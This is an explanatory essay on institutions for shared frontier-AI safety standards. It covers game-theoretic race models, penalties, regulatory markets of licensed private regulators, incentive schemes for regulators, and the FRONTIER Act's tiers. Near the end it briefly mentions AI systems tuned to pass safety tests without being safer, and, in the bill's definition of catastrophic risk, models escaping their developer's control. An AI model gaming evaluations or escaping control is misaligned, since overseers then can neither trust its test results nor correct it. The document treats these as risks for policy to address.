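# How law and institutions can help competing AI developers keep shared safety standards

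## Why competing AI developers find it hard to keep a shared safety standard

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that single out these frontier developers define them by computing power, revenue or spending. A safety standard is a stated requirement for how a developer tests, secures, releases or monitors its models. Frontier developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and safety work takes time and money, so each may want the whole industry to keep a standard and still gain by being the only one to fall short. Economists, lawyers and the developers themselves have proposed institutions to remove that temptation, ranging from industry associations to private regulators that government would license.

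Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and a thorough test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon would take two months. If both run the test or both skip it, neither gains an advantage over the other, but skipping it leaves the public with two untested models. If only one runs it, the other is alone on the market for two months and may keep the customers it wins. Each must decide without knowing what the other will do, and a rival can promise to test without giving anything up.

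Some leaders of these companies have said they would prefer joint restraint. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he answered, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favoured going slower but thought an enforceable agreement with foreign adversaries would be very hard to get. He was not speaking of American rivals. In July, staff from several competing developers signed a joint statement urging Washington to support tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down now. It is good evidence that the signers want the means of restraint, but weaker evidence that any of their employers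 would slow down before their rivals did.

### A collective action problem

Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party does better by holding back, given what it expects the others to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They say a company cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects when it lets that investment drop. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete over everything else.

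Invented numbers make the temptation easier to see. The first figure in each cell is developer A's payoff, the second developer B's.

| | B runs the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the test** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A skips the test** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by skipping the test whatever B does. If B runs it, A earns 5 by skipping instead of 3, and if B doesn't, A earns 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both skip the test and earn 1 each, when they would have earned 3 each if both had run it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

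Trust alone does not help here. Let t be the probability, in A's view, that B will run the test. Askell and colleagues use the rule that A should run the test if the expected payoff from running it, 3t, exceeds the expected payoff from skipping it, 5t + (1 − t) = 4t + 1. But 3t is always less than 4t + 1, even when A is certain that B will run the test (t = 1).

They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four concern the payoffs. Developers have more reason to cooperate when they gain more from mutual compliance (shared upside, the 3), lose less if a rival fails to reciprocate (low exposure, the 0), gain less from cheating (low advantage, the 5) and suffer more when everyone cheats (shared downside, the 1). If one of these payoffs changes enough, trust begins to matter. For example, if an untested model were so likely to backfire on its developer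 that cheating brought 2 instead of 5, A would do at least as well by running the test whenever 3t was at least 2t + (1 − t), which means whenever it thought B was at least 50% likely to run the test too.

Some collective action problems are better left unsolved, such as a price war, which Askell and colleagues observe is good for customers. Safety is different because some of the harm from poor safety falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. This also limits what developers can achieve by agreement among themselves. A standard that suits both A and B may be laxer than the public would choose, because neither developer bears all the harm from an accident.

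### How far a race can push safety down

The table allows only two choices, but a developer can also test a little less than it should. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. The higher μ is, the more the result depends on capability rather than on cutting corners.

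When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, the team would win one time in n anyway, and the cut then adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety (s = 1) if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety.

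Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Letting teams know every team's capability can be safer than letting them know only their own, but only when enmity and μ, the importance of skill, are both low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams, a strong and careful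 one is more likely to win. At enmity 0.5 and μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to about 1.3%.

The teams in this model choose once, and then the race is over. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a static race like this leaves out who can observe and respond to whom. But real developers release one AI system after another and watch each other closely.

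### Repeated play and penalties

Let A and B meet the same choice at every release. Write δ for the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round; a patient developer has a δ near 1. Suppose that each follows a simple rule: run the test as long as the other has always done so, and after any cheating skip it for good. A developer that keeps complying earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). One that cheats earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

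δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So two developers can hold each other to the test without outside help if they value the next round at least half as much as this one. This doesn't guarantee compliance, because mutual cheating is stable at every δ. If each expects the other to skip the test, both skip it. A company also has a low δ if it is running out of money or believes the next model will decide the race. Similarly, Askell and colleagues argue that very rapid progress would bring AI development closer to a single round and weaken the incentive to cooperate.

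Private ordering means rules that firms make and enforce among themselves through contracts, associations or reputation, without a statute. Self-regulation means that an industry body sets the rules for its own members. In repeated play, the simplest form of private ordering, the punishment for skipping a safety test is that every developer skips safety tests, which harms the public as well as the developer that cheated.

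A penalty that falls only on the cheat avoids this. Suppose an association, court or regulator detects cheating with probability p and then imposes a penalty F. If B runs the test, A gets 3 by running it too and an expected 5 − pF by skipping it, so A complies once pF ≥ 2. If B skips the test, A gets 0 by running it and an expected 1 − pF by skipping it, so A complies once pF ≥ 1. When pF ≥ 2, therefore, running the test is A's best choice whatever B does, and A's compliance no longer depends on patience or on trust in B.

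In general, the expected penalty must at least match the largest gain from cheating, so the penalty F must be larger when detection is less likely. F must be at least 4 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and at least 20, or four times the total payoff from a successful cheat, if they catch one in ten. F must be larger still if inspectors sometimes penalise compliant developers by mistake. If they do so with probability f and catch cheats with probability p, the condition becomes (p − f)F ≥ 2.

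Weak penalties have mixed effects. If the expected penalty, pF, is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one tests and the other profits from its restraint. But when developers interact repeatedly, even a small penalty makes compliance easier to sustain. The minimum patience (δ) needed for compliance falls to (2 − pF)/4, so an expected penalty of 1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25.

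### Slow detection, more firms and new entrants

Both conditions assume that cheating is discovered quickly. If B needs k rounds to discover it, A gets 5 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts, and repeated play sustains the test only if δ^k ≥ 0.5. This requires a δ of at least about 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds, and about 0.84 if it takes four. A late fine similarly deters less, because a company discounts a cost it will pay years from now.

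Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a similar result in a fuller model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead that its rival can't undo after discovering it. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms therefore hold back only if the lag between internal development and public knowledge is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten this lag.

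This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge raised the danger. However, their teams learn how strong the others are before making a single choice that nobody can respond to, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond. An institution can separate these two kinds of knowledge when the standard requires testing, since an inspector can confirm that B ran the test without telling A how good B's model is. It cannot do so when the standard limits the speed of progress, because the limit applies to capability itself. Faster detection is also not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational, learning quickly that a rival has stopped can tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first.

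A shared standard is harder to keep when there are more developers. If A thinks each rival is 90% likely to comply, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 90% with one rival but 59% with five. The payoff from cheating may also grow. Suppose that a lone cheat takes 2 from each competitor that tests, and that the other payoffs stay the same. With three developers, cheating then yields 7, and compliance requires δ of about 0.67 or an expected penalty of 4. With five developers, cheating yields 11, and compliance requires δ of 0.8 or an expected penalty of 8.

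Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about market structure. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. However, in the model in *Racing to Ruin*, the limit on how far a race can go holds for any number of firms if they can observe each other perfectly. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop, and once all but one have stopped, the last firm prefers to stop too.

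A newcomer is harder to deter because it has joined no agreement and has no record of good conduct to protect, so it has little to lose if others stop cooperating. Incumbents that keep testing when the newcomer doesn't test receive the payoff of 0 in the table. Expecting an entrant can also stop incumbents from cooperating before one arrives. If h is the chance in each round that an entrant arrives and cooperation collapses, the condition for repeated play becomes δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5. Two developers with a δ of 0.6 can keep testing if they expect no entrant, but not if h is 0.2, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A penalty that applies to the entrant solves the problem, but a fine that applies only to members of an association does not, and it gives them a reason to leave.

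### When safety pays

All of this assumes that cheating is profitable, and in many industries it is not. In the usual economic account, which Askell and colleagues summarise, buyers who can tell how safe a product is, and care, pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it. Its maker also loses reputation and faces lawsuits. In the table, the 5 would then drop below the 3. Pharmaceutical companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

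They doubt that the same forces are strong enough in AI. Customers cannot inspect a large neural network, and even its developers have trouble predicting how it will fail. Many of the harms would fall on third parties, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay. They concede that speed may matter less than their argument assumes, because late entrants can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and often do better. Unless being first brings at least a moderate advantage, A and B would have little reason to skip the test.

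Amodei is the best-known defender of the view that competition can reward safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose it for that reason and tell the employers they turned down, and those employers then adopt the practice. Amodei adds that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. In one example of a company following another, Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

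A reward for compliance has the same effect as a penalty, and in the running example a bonus of 2 for running the test would be enough. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and they can see an announcement about evaluators but not a test that engineers quietly shortened before a release. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing development across the industry requires coordination, some of it legally difficult. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, agrees with him about the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and notes that Anthropic is currently winning it.

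Fear of disaster might also restrain developers, as an institution would. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the outcome depends on how likely a disaster is if both firms race. With one set of parameters that Fudenberg and Koh use, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint when the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, and unrestrained racing by both is no longer an equilibrium when the rate is above 1. Between those rates, either outcome is possible, depending on the firms' expectations. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival is set on racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference suggests that a modest penalty for racing or a credible assurance could change the leader's choice.

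Fear of the risk, however, can't be relied on to prevent a race. The firms in the model know the risk and agree about it, and they count only the loss of their own profits. If a danger is grave for the public but unlikely to ruin a developer, both firms race. The outlook is worse in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms in a large enough market race to build artificial general intelligence even though success has negative expected value for them.

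Experimental evidence also supports this, though laboratory games should be interpreted with caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices followed their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave likewise, the developer with the least commercial success to lose is the most likely to break a standard.

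Safety is profitable when outsiders can observe it and the company that causes harm also suffers from it. Institutions are necessary for the remaining cases, which are hidden shortcuts, rare disasters and injuries to strangers.

### What an institution has to do

Someone must write the standard, and it has to be specific. If A and B have agreed only to "test adequately", neither can tell when the other has cheated, and Askell and colleagues warn that without a clear line companies have nothing definite to respond to. The two-month test prescribes a method, whereas an outcome standard sets the required result and lets each developer decide how to achieve it. For example, an outcome standard might require that a model give no useful help to someone trying to make a weapon. Proposals for regulatory markets, in which developers would have to buy regulation from competing private regulators licensed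 by the government, depend on outcome standards.

Someone must also check compliance quickly, because both p and the length of the lag depend on these checks. The checker needs access to what happens inside a company before it releases a model.

The consequences of cheating must then outweigh the gain and apply to every developer that matters, including newcomers. Fines, lawsuits, higher insurance premiums, expulsion from an association and loss of a licence could all serve as F. A voluntary pledge without any of them relies on reputation and the patience of its signers.

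Finally, the cooperation has to be lawful. Because A and B are competitors, an agreement to hold back their products for two months can look like the kind of bargain antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may keep developers from cooperating on safety, even when their fears about the law are mistaken.

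## Regulatory markets, in which government licenses private regulators

If a statute held developers A and B to the same safety standard, they would not need an agreement with each other. But legislatures work slowly, and few officials know how to test a frontier model. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government decide what result it wants and that licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a law would regulate. They wrote an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), while Clark was at OpenAI.

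### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

Hadfield and Clark argue that existing AI rules have a technical deficit because they do not specify how a system has to perform. Canadian toy rules do this for dolls. A doll fails if a sample of its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within a second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. There is no agreed test of that kind for a "fair" or "robust" AI system. The European Union's AI Act and the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both leave companies to identify and manage their own risks. Governments hope that private standards bodies will supply the detail, but these bodies have mostly supplied procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a business chooses objectives such as fairness,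 assesses its impacts and keeps records, but it makes the technical decisions itself.

Hadfield and Clark also see a democratic deficit in industry standards, because private bodies that answer to no electorate are making political choices. More detailed standards would not fix this. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, its role was uncontroversial because everyone wanted to prevent riverboat explosions. People disagree, however, about how much discrimination to tolerate in a hiring system. Yet the members of ISO's technical committees are mostly engineers employed by the companies that will adopt the standards, and the public cannot read the standards for free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of ISO's AI standards and had to agree not to share them. Help with biological weapons is more like boiler explosions, since nobody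 defends it, but someone still has to decide how small the risk must be and how long a delay is justified to reach that level.

### How the market would work

Government first sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve, either as a metric, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Companies or non-profits then apply for licences to act as private regulators and must show that their methods achieve those outcomes. Government licenses several regulators in each field and requires every firm it wants to regulate to contract with one. The contract, backed by powers that government grants, lets the private regulator impose requirements, demand data and collect fines.

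After licensing private regulators, government oversees their work. It can measure outcomes among each regulator's clients, audit samples of the regulator's work and mount its own attacks on the AI systems the regulator oversees. If a regulator fails, government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Government also has to keep the market competitive. Clark and Hadfield suggest capping each regulator's market share and requiring regulators to hand over a client's test records when the client switches.

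For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark would start with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license applicants whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological toxins. The group would decide what counted as high confidence, review its licensees often at first, and add metrics as it learned more.

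A hypothetical example shows how private regulators might compete. Suppose a government requires that skilled attackers get dangerous help with biological weapons from a released model in at most 5 of every 1,000 attempts. It licenses two regulators, North and South. North has specialists attack each new model for two months, delays its release until the developer has fixed what they find, and charges $6 million per model. South makes its clients run a filter it has written to block dangerous conversations, tests the filter with automated attacks for two weeks, and charges $2 million. Developer A hires South, and developer B hires North.

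A year later, government testers make 10,000 attempts against the models that each regulator oversees, so the ceiling allows 50 successes. They succeed 31 times against North's clients and 80 times against South's. The agency bars South from taking new clients and warns that it will revoke the licence if South exceeds the ceiling again at the next audit. South improves its filter, and the next audit finds 42 successes. South now meets the same ceiling as North for a third of the price and in about a quarter of the time. That gives B a reason to switch from North to South, and North must find a faster method or lose its clients.

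Neither developer could gain by being the only one to skip safety work, because neither could lawfully release a model without a regulator. The same rule would apply to new developers. But developer A could still gain from a regulator that ignored violations. The scheme shifts the temptation to neglect safety from developers to regulators, so government has to remove the regulators' incentive to be lax.

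### How it differs from other kinds of regulation

In command-and-control regulation, officials write detailed rules for firms and punish those that disobey. In a regulatory market, government sets an outcome standard, and an independent company, rather than the developer, chooses how to meet it. That company's licence depends on the result. An ordinary auditor checks a firm against requirements that somebody else wrote, whereas the private regulators North and South each write their own.

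| | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the method | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Command and control** | Government | Government | Government |
| **Outcome standard enforced by government** | Government | The developer | Government |
| **Self-regulation** | The industry | The industry | The industry |
| **Ordinary auditing** | Whoever wrote the standard | The standard's author or the developer | The auditor |
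| **Regulatory market** | Government | The private regulator | The private regulator, under government audit |

### What the precedents show

The nearest equivalent to a regulatory market is the system for regulating lawyers in England and Wales. Lawyers there used to regulate themselves, and in 2001 the Office of Fair Trading found that several of their rules harmed competition and consumers. The Legal Services Act of 2007 created a Legal Services Board, which approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers but does not regulate lawyers itself. To do any of six reserved kinds of work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, a person must get a licence from an approved regulator and pay its fees.

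According to Clark and Hadfield, new business models and providers took about a third of the market within three to six years. The new types of provider were more willing to innovate, and their customers were more satisfied. The nine regulators, however, changed their methods very little. The original regulators had grown out of the old professional bodies, and each regulated a professional title with its own prescribed training, so a solicitor could not easily move to the barristers' regulator. Since the regulators hardly competed, the benefits seem to have come from letting in new kinds of provider. The case therefore supports the licensing structure, but not the hope that competition will make regulators innovate.

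Medical devices provide evidence of a working market for private oversight. Five countries (Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States) accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality management under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which became fully operational in 2017. The manufacturer buys the audit from an authorised private organisation, and the programme sends observers to some audits to check the auditor. Participating manufacturers increased from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when they could choose among 14 auditors. An earlier attempt to give member countries a uniform system of regulation failed after 18 years.

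So a market for audits can grow quickly and cross borders without a treaty on common rules. But governments write the often very detailed requirements that these auditors apply, which makes the programme poor evidence about regulators that invent their own methods. Clark and Hadfield also thought it was too early to judge how well the audits worked.

They draw warnings from two failures. American financial rules came to depend on the ratings of approved credit rating agencies, but for decades no government body supervised the agencies' work. Their top ratings for mortgage securities collapsed in 2008, and by then so many rules relied on the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hardly credible. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing choose and manage the staff who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf. In 2015, government inspectors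 reported that the FAA had overseen only 4% of the people doing this work at suppliers the previous year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. A regulatory market would forbid Boeing from certifying its own products, but in both cases government gave private bodies a public task and then barely supervised how they did it.

### Ball's voluntary version

A compulsory market needs a legislature willing to impose it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes a voluntary one, in which developers could seek certification from a private body authorised by government. In return, developers that met stated conditions would receive a safe harbour, or legal protection, from tort suits (civil claims for damages) over their customers' misuse of a model.

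*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes a legislature authorising a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and proven independence from industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them and audits each developer once a year. Ball's post *Putting Private Governance into Action* adds that a developer loses its liability protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and that the private body can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the body's standards. Government periodically audits the private bodies and can revoke a body's licence if, for example, it ignores breaches. Developers can stay out of the system or leave it.

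When certification is voluntary, a developer that considers only money joins if the yearly cost of certification, including the required safety work, is less than the expected yearly cost of the lawsuits that the safe harbour would block. A private body therefore cannot require safety work that costs more than the expected lawsuits, because its clients would leave. In a compulsory market, a developer that refuses to pay for safety work loses its right to sell the model.

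L also varies between companies. A start-up that could never pay a large judgment gains little from protection against one, so the newcomers that are hardest to bind by agreement would also have the least reason to join. Among established companies, protection is worth most to those whose models are easiest to misuse. Attracting them helps if certification makes them safer, but does harm if they find a lenient certifier.

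Leicht objects in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the scheme needs an overwhelming threat of lawsuits to attract developers. Its supporters would then have a reason to oppose making liability law more reasonable. An essay in The Dispatch argues that developers fear liability because judges might apply it in unforeseen ways. If so, a run of rulings in developers' favour could leave the scheme without participants.

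The safe harbour would also prevent people injured by a misused model from suing a certified developer that had merely been careless. For very large harms, a legislature could instead presume that the developer took reasonable care and let victims try to rebut that presumption. This would give victims more recourse but make developers less likely to join the scheme.

In Ball's scheme, the private bodies write the standards, and government mainly judges whether they are credible and independent. This brings back some of the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark want to remove. The scheme's advantage is political, and Brundage, in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, thought it deserved serious consideration partly because it might succeed in the political climate of the time. Two bills, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, take up the idea of licensing private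 bodies to verify what developers do.

### How to pay a regulator to look hard

Careful testing is expensive, so private regulators need an incentive to find developers' faults, whether developers join the market by choice or are required to by law. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a compulsory market to find out which government payments would make regulators diligent.

The simulation has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can be diligent or lax. Diligence costs it 1 unit of profit, and in the main runs a diligent regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. Companies race in pairs to bring out a new AI system. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and a company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see whether their regulator is diligent before they decide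 whether to skip safety work, so some of them are safe only when the regulator is diligent. Regulators and companies tend to copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

Government cannot see in advance which regulators are diligent, so a flat payment to all of them changes nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator but takes the money back if an unsafe company slips past. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give a regulator these profits:

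| What companies do | Bounty: diligent | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: diligent | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, lax regulators earn more than diligent ones in every row of the table. A bounty above about 1.67 would make diligence profitable as long as companies were unsafe. But companies would respond by behaving safely, leaving regulators with nobody to catch. Regulators would then stop investing, and companies would become unsafe again. In the simulations, no regulator stays diligent in the long run, and companies behave as they would without a regulatory market.

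The vigilant incentive rewards regulators for deterring bad conduct as well as for catching it. When companies are safe only under a good regulator, diligence earns 0.2 and laxity earns nothing, and any payment above 1 makes diligence pay better than laxity. The incentive doesn't eliminate unsafe development, because if companies become safe whatever the regulator does, lax regulators earn more than diligent ones (1.2 against 0.2), so regulators relax and unsafe companies return. But it greatly reduces unsafe development in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where cutting corners is profitable for each company but bad for the companies as a group.

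They also replaced the market with a single government regulator that catches the same 60% of unsafe companies. It did better inside the dilemma zone, where it deterred every company. Outside the zone, it kept punishing risks that were worth taking in the model, whereas private regulators stopped being diligent there because diligence was not profitable. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer the market, since nobody knows in advance which technologies lie in the zone.

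The preference for a market over a government regulator depends on whose losses are counted. The basic model includes only the companies' payoffs. When Bova and colleagues add harm to the public, they find that overregulation matters less, and that it stops being an important concern once the harm is large enough. Overregulation was the government regulator's main fault, so the case for preferring a market is weakest for catastrophic risks.

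Several assumptions favour the market. All regulators are willing to take part, none takes bribes or grows too close to its clients, and government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If government instead discovers only a share q of the misses, a lax regulator keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and diligence is more profitable only if the payment exceeds 1/q. That threshold is 1 if government discovers every miss, 2 if it discovers half and 10 if it discovers one in ten. Bova and colleagues accept that the vigilant incentive needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, and they present private regulators as a complement to that capacity, not a substitute.

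### Outcomes that are hard to measure

Government can license regulators by results only if it can measure the results. Hadfield and Clark write that predicting and constraining an AI system's behaviour requires methods that largely do not exist yet. They propose that government start with a principle, have experts judge applicants against it and develop metrics later. This is workable, but until the metrics exist the experts must assess each regulator's methods, a task the proposal assumes government does poorly. Hadfield and Clark concede that government would still need more technical staff of its own.

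Some AI behaviour can already be measured. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires AI services to refuse at least 95% of test questions they should refuse and at most 5% of those they should answer. But refusal rates measure harm only indirectly, and companies can learn to pass a test without becoming safer. Clark and Hadfield cite carmakers whose software recognised an emissions test and adjusted the car's performance to pass it. They suggest that private regulators keep some of their attack methods secret from their clients. Government could keep its own tests secret from the regulators for the same reason.

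Disasters are too rare to replace such tests as a way to judge regulators. Suppose that a good regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a bad regulator's clients have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the good regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 90% chance. If an official began by thinking a regulator equally likely to be good or bad, then after ten years without a catastrophe the official would still put the chance that it was bad at 48%. So for the gravest risks, government has to judge regulators by tests, near misses and inspections of their work. The ceiling in the case of North and South was enforceable because it applied to attempts that testers could repeat 10,000 times.

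### Lenient regulators, and too few of them

Developers choose their regulator, and a lenient one is likely to be cheaper and quicker. Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because each must achieve the required outcome to keep its licence. Rivals that lost clients to a lax regulator would also have a reason to expose it. This argument holds only for the outcomes the government measures. If its audit covers biological weapons but not cyberattacks, regulators can compete for clients by being lenient about cyberattacks. After errors damaged its reputation, the credit rating agency S&P won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

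Hadfield and Clark add that government could oversee five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. This is an advantage in areas such as hiring software, but not in frontier AI, where there are only a few developers to oversee.

The small number of frontier developers also threatens competition among regulators. Hadfield and Clark admit that a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were building a given kind of AI. If there were five frontier developers and three regulators, each regulator would have one or two clients and would lose at least half its income if a client left, which would give the developers great power over it. Government would also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if the others lacked the staff to take on its clients.

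Hadfield and Clark's main remedy is to make the market global. They imagine seven regulators of facial recognition using three methods: checking the training data, testing the system's results statistically and asking panels of people to judge test cases. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusted, and a company could pick one licensed where it wanted to operate. This would give regulators more clients in a field with many suppliers. It would help less with frontier models, because the same few developers supply most of the world. Frontier regulators could also take on other AI companies, but knowing how to check hiring software is of little use in testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

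Qualified people are also scarce, and many of them work for the developers. Hadfield and Clark hope that the chance to earn money in this market would lead them to leave and found regulators, much as Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the evaluation group METR. Bova and colleagues warn that shared careers and networks are one way regulators come to think like the industry. They expect capture to be harder when there are many regulators, though their model does not test this. Leicht worries that entering the market could come to depend on government favour, which would entrench established regulators. If only one qualified regulator remained, government could still set the required outcome and audit the regulator, but developers could not switch to another, and the regulator would have little reason to improve its methods.

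## Laws and bills that license independent verifiers

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that government licenses or designates to assess whether AI developers or their systems meet a safety standard. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. Illinois and California already have related laws. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, while California will designate verifiers but does not require any developer to hire them.

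Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It followed an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

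### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending include those of affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
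| **Large frontier developer** | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| **Very large frontier developer** | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The auditor in the middle tier checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The IVO in the top tier also judges whether the framework is good enough.

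A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would not need an auditor or an IVO. It would have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a report on a model until it released the model. The higher tiers' requirements would not cover this kind of newcomer, which is the hardest to bind by agreement.

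A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. If more efficient training methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### The test of acceptable risk

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

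A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

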